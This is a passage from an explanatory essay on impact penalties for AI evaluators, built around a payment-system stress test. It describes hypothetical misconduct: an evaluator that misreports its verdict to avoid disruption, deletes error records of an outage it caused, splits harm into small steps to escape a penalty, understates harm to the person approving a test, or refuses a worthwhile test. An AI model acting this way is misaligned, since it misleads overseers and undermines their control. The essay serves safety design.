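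The penalty must also leave out the effects of the verdict itself. Many existing proposals include them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews methods that subtract $\lambda$ times the agent's impact from its reward. These methods usually measure impact by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. For an evaluator, that comparison includes whatever people do after reading its verdict.

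Suppose the company takes the payment system offline for repairs if the evaluator reports less than a 50% chance that it works, and the evaluator receives an impact penalty of 0.05 when this happens. An evaluator that believes the chance is 45% would lose only 0.0025 in accuracy by reporting 50%, so it would misreport to keep the system running. An evaluator with a general wish to leave the world undisturbed therefore has a stake in the outcome, and it favours whichever verdict changes the least.

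*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a way to separate the two kinds of effect. The method rewards an agent only for effects that follow chosen causal paths. For variables off those paths, it uses the values they would have had if the agent had taken a default action. The agent then has no incentive to influence those variables, which is different from trying to leave them unchanged. An evaluator should ideally have no incentive to influence what users do with its verdict, but it should actively try not to cause an outage. Farquhar and colleagues point to a similar division of labour among human judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

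The method needs a good causal model, because experiments generally can't measure the required effects beyond a single time step. An agent with no incentive to influence something may also damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore intend their method for things that are unlikely to go badly wrong unless someone deliberately interferes with them. A payment system under a stress test can easily go wrong by accident, so the agent needs an explicit penalty for damaging it.

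### An older argument about values in science

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar division. In *Values in Science*, Douglas describes the "value-free ideal", under which ethical values may influence which projects scientists choose and which methods they may use, but not what they infer from the evidence. A main objection is that evidence never completely settles a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, it may be right to accept a treatment on weaker evidence if the disease is fatal and has no other treatment than if it is mild.

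In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities instead. Richard Rudner, who had raised the objection, had anticipated this reply and argued that scientists must still decide whether a probability has enough support. Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for an evaluator's final report, since under a proper scoring rule the evaluator does best by reporting its current belief, however much evidence it has. But Rudner's point still applies to the decision to stop testing. A mistake about a payment system usually matters more than one about a photo-sharing app, so avoiding it may justify a more disruptive test.

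Designers can allow for this by giving accuracy more weight on important questions. With ten times the weight, the evaluator runs the stress test whenever $\lambda h$ is below 0.6. The weight must be the same whether the system turns out to be sound or faulty, or the evaluator will bias its reports, like the classifier with a double-weighted class. The company should instead account for its greater fear of missed faults by adjusting the threshold at which it acts.

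### Deciding what counts as harm

The simplest rule would forbid every effect except the answer, but Yudkowsky argued that no physical system could obey it. A computer's hard drive moves as it works, its gravity slightly shifts nearby objects, and chaotic processes such as the weather can magnify these effects. If any effect carries an infinite penalty, every option is infinitely bad and the AI has no way to choose between them.

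Armstrong and Levinstein accept that everything an AI does has some effect, and aim to rule out only important effects. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange. They would penalize the AI according to how much turning it on changes the probabilities of different values. A moving hard drive might alter next month's weather, but not in a way anyone could predict, so it would hardly change the probabilities. An attempt to take over the world would disturb many variables at once. Yudkowsky's argument therefore defeats a ban on all effects but not a penalty on predictable ones. However, one company's outage might barely affect variables this broad, so a penalty designed to catch a takeover could miss everyday harm.

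More specific measures can count the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. It may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, if an evaluator were penalized for the number of records it touched, reading a large set of logs might be penalized almost as heavily as causing an outage.

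In that case there may be no good value of $\lambda$. Suppose the measure assigns a harm of 1 to reading the logs and 2 to the stress test. The logs are then worth $0.04 - \lambda$ and the stress test $0.10 - 2\lambda$. Above $\lambda = 0.05$ the evaluator does neither, and below 0.05 it runs the stress test, so it never chooses the logs. It would choose them at some $\lambda$ only if the measure rated the outage as more than 2.5 times as harmful as reading the logs. Lindner and colleagues warn that if designers lower $\lambda$ in steps until a system does something useful, the system may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

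An evaluator that learns about harm from experience may have to cause the harm first. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to act optimally in the long run in any computable environment. They proved that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, every event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Roughly, the agent can't rule out that something it has stopped trying would now pay off, so it never stops exploring. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that answers one question, and language models already learn from human writing that outages are bad. But it is a good reason not to rely on trial and error to discover irreversible harms.

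### Evasion and excessive caution

An agent penalized for the state it leaves behind may try to erase the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot then puts the vase back, because that is closer to what would have happened without the robot. An evaluator might likewise delete the error records from an outage it caused. But some undoing is desirable, such as removing simulated payments after a test. Lindner and colleagues found that existing methods either allowed both harmful and desirable undoing or prevented both.

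Harm can also go unpenalised if the evaluator spreads it over many small steps. Gurung and colleagues therefore penalise each batch of searches both for what it reveals alone and for what it adds to earlier ones. Suppose their detector estimates a 30% chance that each of two batches leaks a secret on its own, but an 80% chance that the pair does. Neither batch alone exceeds the 50% threshold for a penalty, but the second still gets a penalty of 0.3 for what the two reveal together.

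A penalty may also prevent a test that people would want. A ten-minute outage at night might expose a fault that would otherwise stop payments for a day in December. If the penalty $\lambda h$ is 0.08, the evaluator refuses to run the test. Somebody else has to weigh the benefit of avoiding the December failure, because that benefit depends on what the company does with the verdict, and the evaluator can't count it.

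Most of these weaknesses affect which tests the evaluator runs. A modest error in $h(e)$ may lead to a harmful test or a less certain verdict, but an error in an evaluator's values about outcomes can make the verdict false.

### Limits set from outside

Designers can also restrict what an evaluator does without changing its goal. You et al. recommend limiting a judge's tools and external actions, giving it explicit stopping rules, and letting it pass on cases it can't safely resolve.

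With read-only access, the evaluator could read the payment logs but couldn't send simulated payments. Engineers can check this restriction much more easily than they can check a goal, but it doesn't protect secrets. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts only changes as damage, so by its measure a judge that only read and searched would cause none, even if its searches leaked as much as those in Gurung and colleagues' experiment. A judge that handles private material also needs limits on what it sends out and what it keeps, since You and colleagues warn that stored evidence can leak into later cases.

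Gurung and colleagues tested a filter that removes every named entity from a search before it reaches the web. With the privacy-trained model, the filter cut leaks to 1.1% of chains and lowered the success rate to 52.6%. It left substantially more leaks with the task-only model. An outside limit therefore seems to work better on a system that has also been trained to show some restraint.

A budget limits how much an evaluator does but not which kinds of steps it takes. A stress test might take one minute and use less computing time than a search through a year of logs. A stopping rule based only on the value of evidence can increase the harm. If the evaluator must skip any step that would lower its expected loss by less than 0.05, it can't search the logs but can run the stress test. A sensible rule would set a maximum harm for each step as well as a minimum benefit.

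The best way to handle a test that is harmful but may be worthwhile is to refer the decision to a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. In the payment example, the evaluator would read the logs, report its honest probability and tell the company that a stress test would reduce the uncertainty but cause an outage. The company can then decide, because it knows what it would do with a better answer. Similarly, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

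The surrounding software should block a risky test until somebody approves it, because that is safer than relying on the evaluator to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed every model to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases.

The person who approves the test also needs a reliable estimate of the harm. A verdict seeker gains 0.06 if the company lets it run the stress test instead of reading the logs, so it has a reason to understate the outage. A proper scoring rule makes its verdict honest but doesn't apply to its requests for permission. The estimate should therefore come from engineers or a separate predictor. An evaluator with an accurate penalty in its own goal has less reason to mislead the approver, because it does better by reading the logs when the penalty $\lambda h$ is above 0.06.
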